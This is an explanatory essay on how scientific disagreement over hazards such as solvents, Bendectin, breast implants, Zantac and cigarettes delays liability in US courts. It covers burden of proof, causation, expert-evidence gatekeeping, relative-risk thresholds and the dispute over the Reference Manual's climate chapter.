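# How scientific disagreement about a hazard delays legal accountability for its producers

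## What someone harmed by a product must prove in court

Product liability law lets people recover money from a company whose product has injured them. To win, they must prove that the product caused the injury. This is easy when a ladder snaps, but when the injury is a disease that appears years after exposure and has several possible causes, the proof has to come from scientists, and the claim often fails while they disagree. Cigarettes, leaded petrol and PFAS (a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals) stayed on sale for decades while people argued over their dangers, and courts now hear similar arguments about social media and artificial intelligence. Most of the lawsuits have been in the United States, where the rules vary somewhat from state to state.

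In a hypothetical case, a company makes a solvent for cleaning machine parts. A woman who lives beside the plant has breathed the vapour for ten years, and she also buys the solvent in cans to clean tools in her garage. At fifty-two she develops kidney cancer and sues.

### The claims open to her

She could claim negligence, which means carelessness that does harm. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), a model instruction for jurors, she must prove that the company was negligent, that she was harmed, and that the negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. Her lawyers might argue that a careful company would have trapped the vapour or tested the solvent on animals before selling it.

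Under strict liability, a company is liable for harm from a defective product however careful it was, so she must prove that the product was defective, not that the company was careless. One kind of defect is a manufacturing error. FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* quotes the definition in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American law that many courts follow: the product "departs from its intended design". A contaminated batch of solvent would qualify, but her cans contained what the company intended, so they did not have this kind of defect.

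The claimant would have to prove that the product's design was defective. In *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*, Henderson and Twerski defend the Restatement's rule, which they helped to draft. Under that rule, the claimant in most design cases must show that a reasonable alternative design was available and that without it the product was not reasonably safe. If the product contained a harmful solvent, she would need a chemist to testify that a safer one would have worked at a tolerable price. Some courts ask instead whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.

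Her remaining claim is failure to warn. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025) lists seven elements she must prove. She must show that the company made or sold the solvent, and that its risk was known, or knowable from science generally accepted at the time. The risk must have been a substantial danger in foreseeable use, and one that ordinary consumers would not have recognised. She must also show that the company gave no adequate warning, that she was harmed, and that the missing warning was a substantial factor in causing the harm. Scientific disagreement can defeat this claim before anyone discusses her cancer, because the council's advisers suggest that a risk accepted by only a minority of scientists may not count as knowable.

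Whichever claim she chooses, she has to prove causation.

### More likely than not

The burden of proof is the duty to prove a disputed fact. It normally falls on the party seeking relief, here the neighbour, according to *Schaffer ex. rel. Schaffer v. Weast* (Alliance for Children's Rights, 2018), a summary of a Supreme Court ruling on special education. The company carries the burden on some of its own defences. If it argues that she was careless too, for example by using the solvent with the garage door shut, it must prove both her carelessness and its part in her illness under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 405. Comparative Fault of Plaintiff* (2026).

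In most American civil cases, the standard of proof is the preponderance of the evidence. The Ninth Circuit's *Burden of Proof* instruction, used in federal courts in the western states, defines this as "more probably true than not true", which means a probability above 50%. Lord Hoffmann described a binary system whose only values are 0 and 1 in the House of Lords' child-protection ruling *In re B (Children)* (2008). A judge or jury cannot find that something might have happened, and if the party with the burden of proof falls short, the court treats the event as never having occurred. A plaintiff therefore recovers her whole loss if she persuades the jury to 51%, but nothing if she persuades them only to 49%.

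A plaintiff gets nothing if the evidence makes her claim exactly 50% likely. Under the New Jersey Courts' *Preponderance of the Evidence (short version)* (1998), when the evidence on an issue is equally balanced, the party with the burden of proof has failed on that issue.

Sometimes the evidence on each side is equally strong. The US Department of Labor once decided such ties in the worker's favor, under a "true doubt" rule for benefit claims by sick miners and injured dock workers. Andrew Ondecko, a coal miner for 31 years, won benefits before an administrative judge under this rule because the evidence was evenly balanced on whether he had black lung disease and whether it had disabled him. In *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the Supreme Court struck down the rule by six votes to three. Justice O'Connor wrote for the majority that, under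 the federal statute on agency procedure, the worker must lose a tie. Ondecko sought statutory benefits, not damages from a producer, but a plaintiff suing a producer also loses when the evidence is evenly balanced.

### Can it cause the disease, and did it?

Someone who blames a product for a disease must prove both general and specific causation. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, written for judges, defines general causation as whether an agent can cause a disease, and specific causation as whether it did so in a particular individual (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011). For example, a woman who blames a solvent for her kidney cancer must show that the solvent can cause kidney cancer and that it caused hers.

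Researchers cannot ethically give people a suspected poison to see who falls ill. The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025) describes the alternatives. Toxicologists can control the dose exactly, but they work with animals and with human cells in a dish, so a positive result in mice may not hold for people. Epidemiologists study people but cannot control their exposures, and an excess of cancers near a factory may have another local cause.

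Courts usually give more weight to epidemiology when deciding general causation. Geistfeld (2001) points out in *Scientific Uncertainty and Causation in Tort Law* that epidemiology is slow and expensive, and requires many people who have already been exposed. The first people to fall ill therefore tend to sue before the study that would help them exists, and their illnesses become data for later claimants.

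Another difficulty in proving specific causation is that kidney cancer also occurs in smokers and in people with no known exposure to anything that might cause it. *Causal Chains and Statistical Links* (Brennan, 1988) argued that because scientists did not understand the molecular origins of cancer, they could not say that a given carcinogen had caused any individual tumour. They could only estimate proportions across a population. The neighbour's lawyers have to use those group statistics to show what caused her cancer, and a judge may first exclude their expert's method as unreliable.

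### Why a tie goes to the company

If a jury hears two well-qualified scientists, one on each side, and finds them equally convincing on whether a solvent causes kidney cancer, the claimant loses. The company only has to keep the question open; it does not have to prove that the solvent is safe. If nobody has studied the solvent, the company does not have to do even that. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* explains that a claimant with the burden of proof loses when neither side presents evidence.

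There are decent reasons for this default. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a ruling on overtime pay, the Supreme Court defended the preponderance standard because it splits the risk of error roughly equally between the parties. Baroness Hale worried in *In re B (Children)* that if suspicion were enough, the accused would have to prove that nothing happened. A solvent maker would find it about as hard to prove that its product has never given anyone cancer. And if companies had to pay whenever a hazard was possible, they would withdraw some harmless and useful products, or raise prices to cover the claims. A worse, less studied solvent might replace a good one.

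Geistfeld illustrates the fairness argument with numbers. Suppose that animal and laboratory studies alone point to a real human carcinogen 30% of the time. In a hundred cases that rest on such studies, courts that accept them as proof would make 70 companies pay for cancers their products did not cause, while courts that require epidemiology that does not yet exist would leave 30 deserving claimants with nothing. Neither rule divides the errors evenly between the two sides, so a court that cares equally about both should choose the rule with fewer errors and require epidemiology.

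The conclusion follows from the argument's inputs, but two of them are open to dispute. The 30% is an assumption, and Geistfeld accepts that the conclusion reverses if such studies are right more than half the time. The equal weighting of the two errors is a value judgement. Someone who thinks leaving a sick person uncompensated is more than about two and a third times (70 divided by 30) as bad as making an innocent company pay would accept the animal studies.

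A further difficulty with the idea of shared risk is that mistakes about general causation don't even out across cases. When drivers dispute who ran a red light, each case has its own facts, so over many cases the mistakes fall on both sides. But whether the solvent can cause kidney cancer is the same question for everyone on the neighbour's street. If it does cause the disease and the scientific evidence is evenly balanced, every one of those households will lose until the evidence shifts in their favour.

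The default also weakens a company's incentive to test its solvent, because testing may create the evidence that the neighbour lacks. Geistfeld concedes that such manufacturers "typically choose ignorance", and that no single claimant will find it worthwhile to pay for a large study, but he does not think this justifies shifting the burden of proof. He thinks the woman has a better claim as a buyer than as a neighbour, because the label on her cans should have told her that the solvent *might* cause cancer, and animal studies are enough to establish that. The company kept this uncertainty from her, so it should not escape paying by relying on it. The vapour over the fence involved no sale and no label, so for that exposure she must still prove that the solvent is a carcinogen.

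### Where the disagreement comes from

Scientists may disagree about the solvent because the question is hard. Brennan describes such a dispute from around 1980 over what share of American cancer deaths came from carcinogens at work. One study filed with the federal workplace safety agency estimated 20%, while the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto estimated 4%. With about 400,000 cancer deaths a year, those estimates meant 80,000 and 16,000 deaths. When nobody knows how the disease begins, researchers can differ this much in good faith, and sometimes the doubters turn out to be right.

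A plaintiff faces a different problem when few scientists have studied the hazard, which leaves little to disagree about. Geistfeld cites an estimate that scientists had studied only six or seven thousand of more than 55,000 commercial chemicals by the early 1990s. If the solvent is one of the unstudied chemicals, the company's expert can truthfully testify that no study links it to kidney cancer.

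Manufactured doubt is uncertainty that a producer creates or exaggerates to delay regulation or liability. The solvent maker might pay consultants to reanalyse a study that found extra cancers among its workers until the extra cancers disappear, or it might withhold the results of its own rat experiments and then tell the public that the evidence is thin. A finding is not wrong just because a company paid for it, and a producer may have good grounds for attacking a weak study. Manufactured and genuine doubt also overlap, since doubt is easiest to exaggerate where some of it is real.

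Honest dispute, missing research and manufactured doubt can look the same to a jury. In each case, the claimant's expert says the product caused the harm, the company's expert says it did not, and a tie has the same result whatever its cause. But honest dispute may need only time and better data, while someone has to fund the missing research or expose the manufactured doubt.

### Documents, MDLs and bellwether trials

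Disclosure usually starts with the company's own files. Before an American trial, in a stage called discovery, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, send written questions and examine witnesses under oath. The neighbour can ask for the solvent maker's animal tests, its medical staff's emails and its contracts with outside scientists. She cannot get its confidential legal advice, and a judge may refuse requests that are out of proportion to the case. Judges can also order both sides to keep the documents confidential, which may stop the neighbour's lawyers from telling her doctor what they learn.

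A plaintiff normally gets the company's files only after she has sued, and the company can first ask the judge to dismiss her complaint if it alleges too little. The standard of proof also stays the same when the company controls the evidence. In an overtime case, workers asked for a stricter standard against their employer, partly because the employer controlled much of the evidence, and the Supreme Court unanimously refused.

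A sick person can seldom afford this kind of lawsuit alone. When many people sue over the same product in different federal courts, a panel of judges can send the cases to a single judge for pretrial work, which is called multidistrict litigation (MDL). The claimants' lawyers can then share the cost of hiring experts and reading the documents. But if the judge finds their evidence on general causation inadequate, thousands of claims can fail together.

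The judge may then hold a few bellwether trials, which are test cases tried first to show how the others might end. A verdict for the neighbour would bind only her and the company, but both sides would use it to estimate what the remaining claims are worth, and most MDL cases that get that far settle. A few trials can give a misleading estimate, particularly if each side has picked its strongest cases.

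### Regulation before harm

These lawsuits begin after people are ill, but a regulator can restrict the solvent before anyone is. It does not have to prove specific causation, because there is no individual claimant. Geistfeld writes that animal and laboratory studies can be enough for an agency to regulate the solvent as a human carcinogen, even when they are not enough for the neighbour to win in court. How much proof the agency needs depends on its statute, and some statutes contain precautionary standards, which let it act on a risk before harm is proved.

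Regulation does not ordinarily pay an injured person's hospital bills, which is a large part of the case for keeping lawsuits. Brennan wanted an agency both to prevent exposures and to compensate the injured, because he thought courts could not handle statistical evidence of cause. But agencies also depend on research, much of it from the companies they regulate, so missing studies and manufactured doubt can delay them too.

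### Four dates for measuring delay

Four dates make it possible to compare the delay across very different products. The first credible public warning is the earliest date on which a scientist or public body said openly, with evidence, that the product might cause the harm. First internal knowledge is the date when people inside the company first had such evidence. The first lawsuit is the first claim for that harm. The first lasting payment is the first money a producer paid under a settlement or a judgment that survived any appeal.

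Suppose a solvent maker's laboratory found tumours in rats in 1988, a university team published a warning in 1996, the first neighbour sued in 2003, and the company paid in 2017. The company would have known about the tumours eight years before the public was warned, and it would have paid 21 years after the warning and 14 years after the first lawsuit.

The date of internal knowledge is the least certain of the four, because it is based on the oldest document released so far and can move earlier as more files are opened. A long gap between dates doesn't prove injustice. The evidence for the 1996 warning may have been weak when the university team published it, and good evidence may have arrived only in 2012. If the warning was wrong, no payment should be made and the date of payment should stay blank.

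## How courts judge scientific evidence of causation

The neighbour needs expert witnesses to prove that the solvent caused her kidney cancer. Her lawyers might ask an epidemiologist to report on whether the solvent can cause the disease, and a cancer doctor to report on whether it caused hers. The company's lawyers question both experts under oath and then ask the judge to exclude their testimony. If the judge agrees, she has no evidence on a point she must prove, and the company can ask for summary judgment, which a judge grants when no reasonable jury could find for the other side. If the judge grants it, her case ends without a jury comparing her experts' evidence with the company's.

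In expert gatekeeping, the judge decides whether an expert's method is reliable enough for the jury to hear the testimony. The judge should not decide at this stage which side is right about the hazard. But few judges have scientific training, and it is hard to judge a method without forming a view of the conclusion.

### Daubert, Joiner and Rule 702

The federal test for admitting scientific evidence comes from a case about Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The families of Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller, two boys with malformed limbs, sued its maker, Merrell Dow. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, none of which found that the drug caused birth defects. The families' eight experts relied on animal and laboratory tests, the drug's chemical structure and an unpublished reanalysis of the human data. The lower courts excluded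 the experts' testimony because scientists did not generally accept this approach.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court rejected general acceptance as the sole test. It told federal judges to ask whether the expert's reasoning is scientifically valid and whether it fits the question in the case. They can consider whether anyone has tested the theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers, and how widely scientists accept it. The new standard was more open to new scientific ideas, but it also made judges responsible for a decision that the old test had largely left to scientists.

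The *Daubert* justices told judges to look at methods, not conclusions. Four years later, in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Court weakened that distinction. Robert Joiner, an electrician who had smoked, blamed his lung cancer partly on PCBs, industrial chemicals that had contaminated the fluid in the transformers he repaired. His experts cited tumours in infant mice injected with huge doses, and four studies of workers, none of which clearly tied PCBs to lung cancer. The Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data, so a judge can reject an expert's opinion even if the methods behind it are respectable. The Court also told appeal judges to defer to the trial judge on such rulings, so opposite rulings on similar evidence can both survive an appeal.

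Since December 2023, the wording of Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony, has required the party offering an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's conditions. These include sufficient data, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. The burden was not new, but the committee behind the amendment wanted to correct judges who had treated thin data or careless reasoning as something for the jury to weigh. The neighbour must persuade the judge that her expert's work is more likely than not reliable. She does not have to show that the expert is right, although after *Joiner* the two questions can be hard to separate.

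### From association to cause

If people who use a solvent get more kidney cancer than other people, the solvent may be the cause, but the users may also smoke more, or the excess may be due to chance. In a 1965 lecture, the English statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine things to consider before deciding that an association is causal, and expert witnesses still work through his list.

For the solvent, experts would ask how strong the association is, whether different researchers have found it in different places, and whether it is specific to kidney cancer. They would check that the exposure came before the disease and that people with heavier exposure had higher rates of it. A plausible biological mechanism would strengthen the case, as would a finding that fitted what scientists already knew about the disease. Experimental evidence, such as a fall in cancers after a plant stopped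 using the solvent, would also help, as would an analogy with a similar chemical known to be harmful. Only the timing is essential. Hill gave the factors no weights and set no minimum score, so two competent experts can apply the same list and disagree.

California judges decide whether to admit expert testimony under a test from *Sargon* (2012), a dispute over lost profits on a dental implant. A judge excludes an opinion that rests on material experts cannot reasonably use, on reasons that the material does not support, or on speculation. The judge must not choose between competing experts or resolve scientific controversies. Judge Carolyn Kuhl describes *Sargon* at length in the Superior Court of California's *Social Media Cases* (2025), a ruling on eleven experts in lawsuits over social media.

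In *Onglyza* (2023), patients claimed that the diabetes drug saxagliptin caused heart failure. Their expert relied on SAVOR, a randomised trial in which patients on the drug had more hospital admissions for heart failure. The trial's investigators had not expected this and warned that it might be a false positive, because they had tested for many outcomes. If a drug has no effect, twenty independent tests at the usual 5% threshold still have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive. The expert admitted that the finding could have been due to chance but still concluded that it was enough to show causation. He did not consider other human studies that had found no such risk, and he used animal studies that he conceded he was not qualified to analyse. The appeal court upheld the decision to exclude his testimony and found fault with how he handled six of Hill's nine factors.

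In *Garner v. BNSF* (2024), by contrast, an appeal court reversed a trial judge's decision to exclude the plaintiff's three causation experts and dismiss his case. The plaintiff's father, a railway worker, had breathed diesel exhaust for years and died of non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. The judge had ruled as he did partly because no study had linked the exhaust to that particular cancer. The appeal court said that an expert does not need a study that states the expert's own conclusion, because few researchers may have looked at the question and the first victims of a new hazard should not lose for that reason. One expert, Dr Salmon, had also drawn a stronger conclusion than the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, whose review seemed to disclaim a link with lymphoma. The court said that reasonable scientists could differ about this.

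The two decisions can be reconciled because Salmon had little direct evidence and made a reasoned judgement from it, while the *Onglyza* expert had more evidence and ignored the part that contradicted his opinion. This distinction helps claimants when there is a real gap in the research. It helps them less when a company has filled the gap with its own reassuring studies, because their expert must then explain why those studies are wrong.

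### Why doubling the risk became a threshold

Even if a plaintiff proves that a solvent can cause kidney cancer, she still has to prove that it caused hers. Experts often try to show this with the relative risk, which is the rate of a disease among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people.

Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 unexposed people get kidney cancer each year. Among 100,000 exposed people there will be 10 × RR cases. Ten of those would have happened anyway, so the solvent accounts for the other 10 × (RR − 1). Dividing the extra cases by all the cases gives the share due to the solvent:

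**Probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR**

| Relative risk | Cases per 100,000 exposed people | Extra cases | Probability of causation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 1.2 | 12 | 2 | about 17% |

If nothing else distinguishes the neighbour from the other exposed patients, this share is also the probability that the solvent caused her cancer. She needs a relative risk above 2, because at exactly 2 the evidence is evenly balanced and she loses. The defence lawyer Nathan Schachtman keeps a running list of court decisions on this argument on his blog, Tortini. In one influential example, after the Supreme Court sent *Daubert* back, the Ninth Circuit excluded the families' experts in 1995, partly because none could say that Bendectin more than doubled the risk of limb defects.

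That ruling turned a way of estimating specific causation into a condition for hearing the expert at all. A relative risk of 1.2 can reflect a real effect. If it does, the solvent causes kidney cancer, so general causation holds, even though most exposed patients would have become ill without it. Brown reports in *Aerotoxic Syndrome and the Future of Toxic Tort Law* that the legal scholar Lucinda Finley found trial judges in the Ninth Circuit demanding a doubled risk even for products that nobody had yet studied in people.

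The expert's calculation in *Garner* shows how much the two questions can differ. Salmon estimated that the father's exposure would cause between 2,864 and 3,875 extra cancers per million people, or at most about four per thousand. Roughly 20 in every thousand Americans develop non-Hodgkin lymphoma in their lifetime anyway. Even if every extra cancer were a lymphoma, the relative risk would be only about 1.2. The appeal court let a jury hear Salmon's opinion that the exhaust was more likely than not a cause, but his risk estimate alone would not have put the probability above 50%.

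### Where the formula misleads

The formula counts only extra cases, so it can miss people who would have developed the disease anyway but got it earlier because of the exposure. Suppose that by the age of seventy, 100 of every 10,000 unexposed people and 120 of every 10,000 exposed people have had the cancer. The formula attributes 20 of the 120 cases to the solvent. But the solvent might also have made the other 100 people ill at sixty instead of sixty-five, in which case it harmed all 120. A study that only counted cases by seventy would miss this. For this reason, the epidemiologist Sander Greenland has argued for decades that courts are wrong to treat the formula as the probability of causation. The company can fairly reply that the neighbour has to prove that the solvent brought the disease on earlier, not just that it could have.

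An average can also hide differences between people. Suppose a fifth of the exposed people carry a gene that gives them a relative risk of 5 from the solvent, which is harmless to everyone else. The average relative risk is then 1.8, which gives a probability of 44%, so every claimant loses, even though the probability is 80% for carriers and zero for everyone else. If two-fifths of people carried the gene, the average would rise to 2.6 and every claimant could win, including those whose illness the solvent did not cause. Better evidence about the individual, such as a genetic test, a dose estimate or a doctor's work to rule out other causes, can move the probability far from the average.

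Random errors about who was exposed usually lead researchers to underestimate the relative risk, as Green and colleagues explain. If the true relative risk is 2.5 but a third of the people recorded as exposed never breathed the vapour, the study will tend to show a relative risk of 2. These recording errors lower the neighbour's probability of causation from 60% to 50%, so she loses her case.

Other errors exaggerate the risk. A mother whose baby has a birth defect may remember a pill or a mild fever that another mother has forgotten, which epidemiologists call recall bias. Green and colleagues point out that appeal judges in a Bendectin case were wrong to think that a confidence interval, the range statisticians put around an estimate, could correct for this, because it measures only random error. Smokers get lung cancer at more than ten times the rate of non-smokers, a difference that is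 hard to explain by bias or by some other habit they share. Tortini's *Small Relative Risks and Causation (General & Specific)* makes the defence's point that small relative risks deserve more suspicion. That is reasonable, but it also means that weak effects are harder to prove and, even when proved, are no use to a plaintiff in court.

This last result follows from paying claimants in full when the probability of causation is above 50% and nothing when it is below, rather than from the formula itself. If 1,200 exposed people have kidney cancer and the relative risk is 1.2, the solvent caused 200 of their cancers and the company pays nobody. If 900 people have it and the relative risk is 3, the solvent caused 600 and the company pays all 900. A weak carcinogen that reaches millions of people can therefore cause more deaths than a strong one that reaches a few hundred workers, without ever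 costing its producer anything. Under proportional liability, each claimant would instead receive a share of her loss equal to the probability that the solvent caused her cancer.

### Bendectin and breast implants

Those who doubted that Bendectin caused birth defects were right. Scientists studied the drug unusually thoroughly and did not find that it did. Green and colleagues mention two researchers who dealt with faulty memories by checking mothers' recollections against their medical records in a study of Bendectin and heart defects. Some juries still found for the families, and judges overturned their verdicts. Merrell Dow stopped selling Bendectin in 1983 because of the cost of the litigation, and American women had no approved drug for morning sickness until 2013, when regulators approved the same combination of ingredients under another name.

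Women with silicone breast implants reported joint pain, exhaustion and autoimmune diseases, and in 1991 a jury ordered the manufacturer Dow Corning to pay one of them, Mariann Hopkins, $7.3 million. Her lawyers had evidence that the company knew it needed long-term safety studies and had concealed unfavourable test results. In 1994, manufacturers agreed to a settlement of over $4 billion. That summer, Mayo Clinic researchers published a study comparing 749 women who had implants with similar women who did not, and found no higher rate of these diseases in those with implants. Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy the following year.

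A court-appointed panel of scientists reported in 1998 that the evidence did not show a link between the implants and systemic disease (disease throughout the body), and an Institute of Medicine committee reached the same view in 1999. The implants often ruptured or caused the tissue around them to harden, and women had good claims for those injuries. But companies paid billions of dollars for systemic disease that their product probably had not caused.

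By 2000, some claimants were alleging an "atypical" disease instead. Green and colleagues describe a federal case in Arizona in which the judge excluded experts who could not say how a doctor would diagnose the disease. Without a way to tell who has a disease, researchers cannot count cases, so no study could show the experts to be wrong.

These cases support gatekeeping, and waiting when a large study is on its way, but they are less useful as a model for other hazards. Brown reports that the philosopher Carl Cranor and the toxicologist David Eastmond argue that courts drew too general a lesson from Bendectin, since most substances never get that much research. A claimant's animal tests look weak against 30 studies that found no harm, but they may be the best evidence available when there are no studies of people. The companies' critics could also have asked for neutral research earlier,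 as people exposed to PFAS later did through a settlement that created the C8 Science Panel.

### Trying causation first

A judge can split a trial into phases and have the jury decide causation before it hears about anything else. In 1985 a federal judge in Ohio did this for more than 800 claims against Merrell, the maker of Bendectin. The jury decided that the families had not proved that the drug caused birth defects, so it never considered how the company had behaved. Twenty years earlier, Merrell had pleaded no contest to criminal charges over false data about its cholesterol drug MER/29. A jury that knew this might have trusted the company's scientists less, but it might also have wanted to punish the company for a birth defect that Bendectin had not caused.

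Dow Corning's conduct illustrates why courts should try causation separately from misconduct. Hiding a test result is wrong, but it does not mean that silicone causes immune disease, and jurors who have just read a damning memo may find it hard to separate the two questions. A trial on causation alone can also save months if the claimant loses.

Problems arise when the company has interfered with the science. Jurors in the first phase have to decide how much weight to give each study, and to do that they need to know whether the company wrote some of the studies or suppressed unfavorable ones. If there are few studies because the company chose not to test its product, jurors who do not know this may take the shortage as a sign that the product is safe.

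Judge Vince Chhabria tried to draw the line in *Hardeman v. Monsanto* (2019), a bellwether trial over the weedkiller Roundup. He kept most of the evidence about Monsanto's public relations and dealings with regulators out of the first phase, which covered causation, but said evidence that the company had manipulated study results might be admissible. Edwin Hardeman still won on causation, and after the second phase the jury awarded him about $80 million, which Chhabria later reduced to about $25 million. Chhabria's line is sensible in principle, but some conduct falls on both sides of it. For example, a review article that a company secretly drafts for an academic to sign is both public relations and part of the literature that the experts cite.

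### "Junk science" and the cost of strictness

American businesses complain that judges admit too much scientific evidence. The American Tort Reform Association's *The Junk Science Playbook* (2026) describes claimants' lawyers, laboratories and campaign groups working together to produce studies for lawsuits. The association, which lobbies to limit such suits, wants states to adopt the 2023 changes to Rule 702.

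People with money at stake can also exaggerate a danger, which is the reverse of manufactured doubt. The best example is Zantac, a heartburn drug. A laboratory called Valisure told regulators in 2019 that the drug could form NDMA, a carcinogen. It had heated the drug to 266 degrees Fahrenheit in one test and added a lethal amount of salt in another. Emails disclosed in the litigation showed that Valisure had coordinated its work with a claimants' lawyer. Lawyers paid a second laboratory $2.2 million. In 2022 Judge Robin Rosenberg, who was handling the federal cases, excluded the claimants' experts.

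The association is less convincing about IARC. It mocks the agency for putting processed meat in the same category as plutonium, but IARC's categories rank the strength of the evidence that something can cause cancer, not how much cancer it causes. And IARC mostly reviews substances that scientists already suspect, so its clearing very few is not surprising.

Cranor, Finley and the evidence scholar Margaret Berger make the opposite complaint, that strict judges throw out sound evidence. Scientists rarely have one decisive study, so they combine human data, animal experiments and knowledge of how a chemical acts in the body. A judge who examines each piece separately can reject them all because none proves the case alone. Brown applies this argument to flight crews who say that engine oil leaking into cabin air has damaged their nerves. Their exposures are brief and seldom measured, and there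 are too few crew members for the large studies that judges prefer. Brown would let their experts reason from all the evidence together, as long as they explained each step, and would not change the burden of proof.

In *Milward v. Acuity* (2011), the best-known decision of this kind, a federal appeal court let a toxicologist testify that benzene can cause a rare leukaemia, based on the combined weight of several kinds of evidence. Schachtman thinks the decision was a disaster. Tortini's *How Science Works in the New Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2026) calls the toxicologist's work a reworking of other people's data to suit a lawsuit, and notes that Cranor was himself an expert witness for the claimant, Brian Milward. Milward eventually lost because judges excluded his expert on specific causation.

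Schachtman is right that scientists should check each study for flaws before combining it with others. But they do then combine them, and several imperfect studies with different weaknesses can be more persuasive together than any one alone. The disagreement is over whether a judge or a jury should decide whether an expert has combined them badly.

Mistakes on either side are hard to count because no one can tell that a judge was wrong until someone does the missing research. That research usually comes too late for the people who lost. A claimant whose case ends in 2010 cannot ordinarily sue again when a better study appears in 2015, even if the company that won is still selling the product.

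### The fight over the judges' manual

Judges who need help with the science can consult the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which contains the epidemiology guide by Green and colleagues. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts, produces it with the National Academies. The fourth edition, the first in almost fifteen years, came out on 31 December 2025 with a new chapter on climate science. At the time, oil companies were fighting about two dozen lawsuits seeking money for the effects of climate change.

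On 29 January, 27 Republican state attorneys general demanded that the center withdraw the climate chapter, which they said favoured the claimants. Eight days later the center's director, Judge Rosenberg, who had excluded the Zantac experts, told them that the center had withdrawn it. Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026) reported that her letter was one sentence long. *Scientists Condemn Removal of Climate Chapter From US Judges Reference Manual* reported that 28 of the manual's authors called the removal a "political attack" and said it would leave judges dependent on the parties' paid witnesses.

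The National Academies kept the chapter online for another six months. President Trump then ordered officials to look into the academies' funding, Clark (2026) reported in *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process*. On 7 August the academies took the chapter down during an independent review. The National Academy of Sciences' *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual* (2026) says the review concerns how the chapter came about, not "the validity of climate science".

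Jessica Wentz and Radley Horton of Columbia University wrote the chapter, drawing on a 2020 article they had written with their colleague Michael Burger. Burger also works with a law firm that represents many of the governments suing oil companies. An analysis for the Oversight Project, a conservative group, found a 23% match between the two texts, according to the National Law Review's *The Venerable Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence Becomes Engulfed in Controversy* (2026). In September, Republican investigators in the House of Representatives released emails about the drafting. In *Behind the Scenes at the National Academies*, a critic's account, Pielke (2026) reports that the academies first invited Burger to write the chapter. The judicial center decided in 2023 that his litigation work made this "inadvisable", but he continued to contribute to the drafts.

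Mogensen's *Top U.S. science advisory body removes climate chapter from judge's manual* reports that Wentz and Horton told the attorneys general, in reply, that scientists and judges had reviewed the chapter to the same standard as the others. The conflict of interest was serious, and readers should have known about Burger's part in the work, but this does not mean the chapter was wrong. The judicial center could have commissioned a fresh review or another author before it removed the text. By acting within eight days, it let officials on one side of a legal fight decide what judges could read about the evidence.

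Schachtman points out that the glossary to the manual's new guide on how science works wrongly defines a p-value as the probability that there is no real effect, given the data. The manual's chapter on statistics correctly defines it as the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no effect. A judge who relied on the glossary might think that a p-value of 0.05 meant a 95% chance that the solvent was harmful, and that a p-value of 0.2 meant an 80% chance. Both figures would seem to exceed the 50% standard of proof, but neither is the probability that the neighbour has to prove.

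## Foreseeability and time limits

Even if a judge admits the neighbour's experts and a jury believes them, the company can still defeat her claim by arguing that nobody could have known the solvent was dangerous when it sold her the cans, so it had nothing to warn her about. It may also argue that she should have known about the danger years before she sued, so she sued too late. A long scientific dispute helps with both arguments, because proof arrives long after the sale, and she has reason to suspect the solvent for years before then.

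### What the cigarette makers could have known

A company is negligent only if it could have foreseen the harm, and many states apply the same limit to claims that it failed to warn. A company using the state-of-the-art defence argues that nobody could have known of the danger from the science of the time. American judges considered this defence in the smoking cases of the 1960s.

Frank Lartigue of New Orleans started smoking in 1899, when he was nine, and his wife testified that he smoked at least two packs a day. Surgeons removed his cancerous larynx in October 1954, and he died of lung cancer the following July. His widow sued R.J. Reynolds and Liggett & Myers for negligence and for breach of an implied warranty, a promise of fitness that the law reads into a sale. The trial judge told jurors to reject the warranty claim if a reasonably careful company could not have foreseen the cancer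 from the medical knowledge available when it started. The jurors found for the companies without giving reasons. The judge believed they had not been persuaded that smoking caused Lartigue's cancer, and he regretted not asking them. We therefore cannot tell from the verdict what they thought the companies could have known.

The widow appealed and lost. Judge Wisdom wrote in *Lartigue v. R. J. Reynolds Tobacco Company* (1963) that Louisiana held food companies strictly liable and that cigarette makers belonged in the same class. Under that rule, a bottler had to pay for a decomposed housefly in a cola, however clean its plant, because the trade knew such accidents happened and could cover them in its prices. But he wrote that a manufacturer did not insure its customers against "unknowable risks".

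Wisdom also approved a negligence instruction under which the companies could have known of the danger only if medical science had discovered it and made it public. Read literally, the instruction would protect a company that had found the danger in its own laboratory and kept quiet. The trial judge had qualified it by telling jurors to consider whether the companies should have tested their products.

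Edwin Green smoked Lucky Strikes from the mid-1920s until February 1956, when he learned that he had lung cancer. He sued the American Tobacco Company in December 1957 and died two months later. The trial judge put specific questions to the jury, and Judge Coleman set out the answers in *Green v. American Tobacco Company* (1968). The jurors decided that Lucky Strikes were a cause of the cancer that killed Green, but that the company, using reasonable skill and foresight, could not have known of the danger by 1 February 1956, so the company won.

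That second answer was generous, since epidemiologists in Britain and the United States had published studies linking smoking to lung cancer in 1950. But by then Green had been smoking for about 25 years, and a warning might have come too late to save him.

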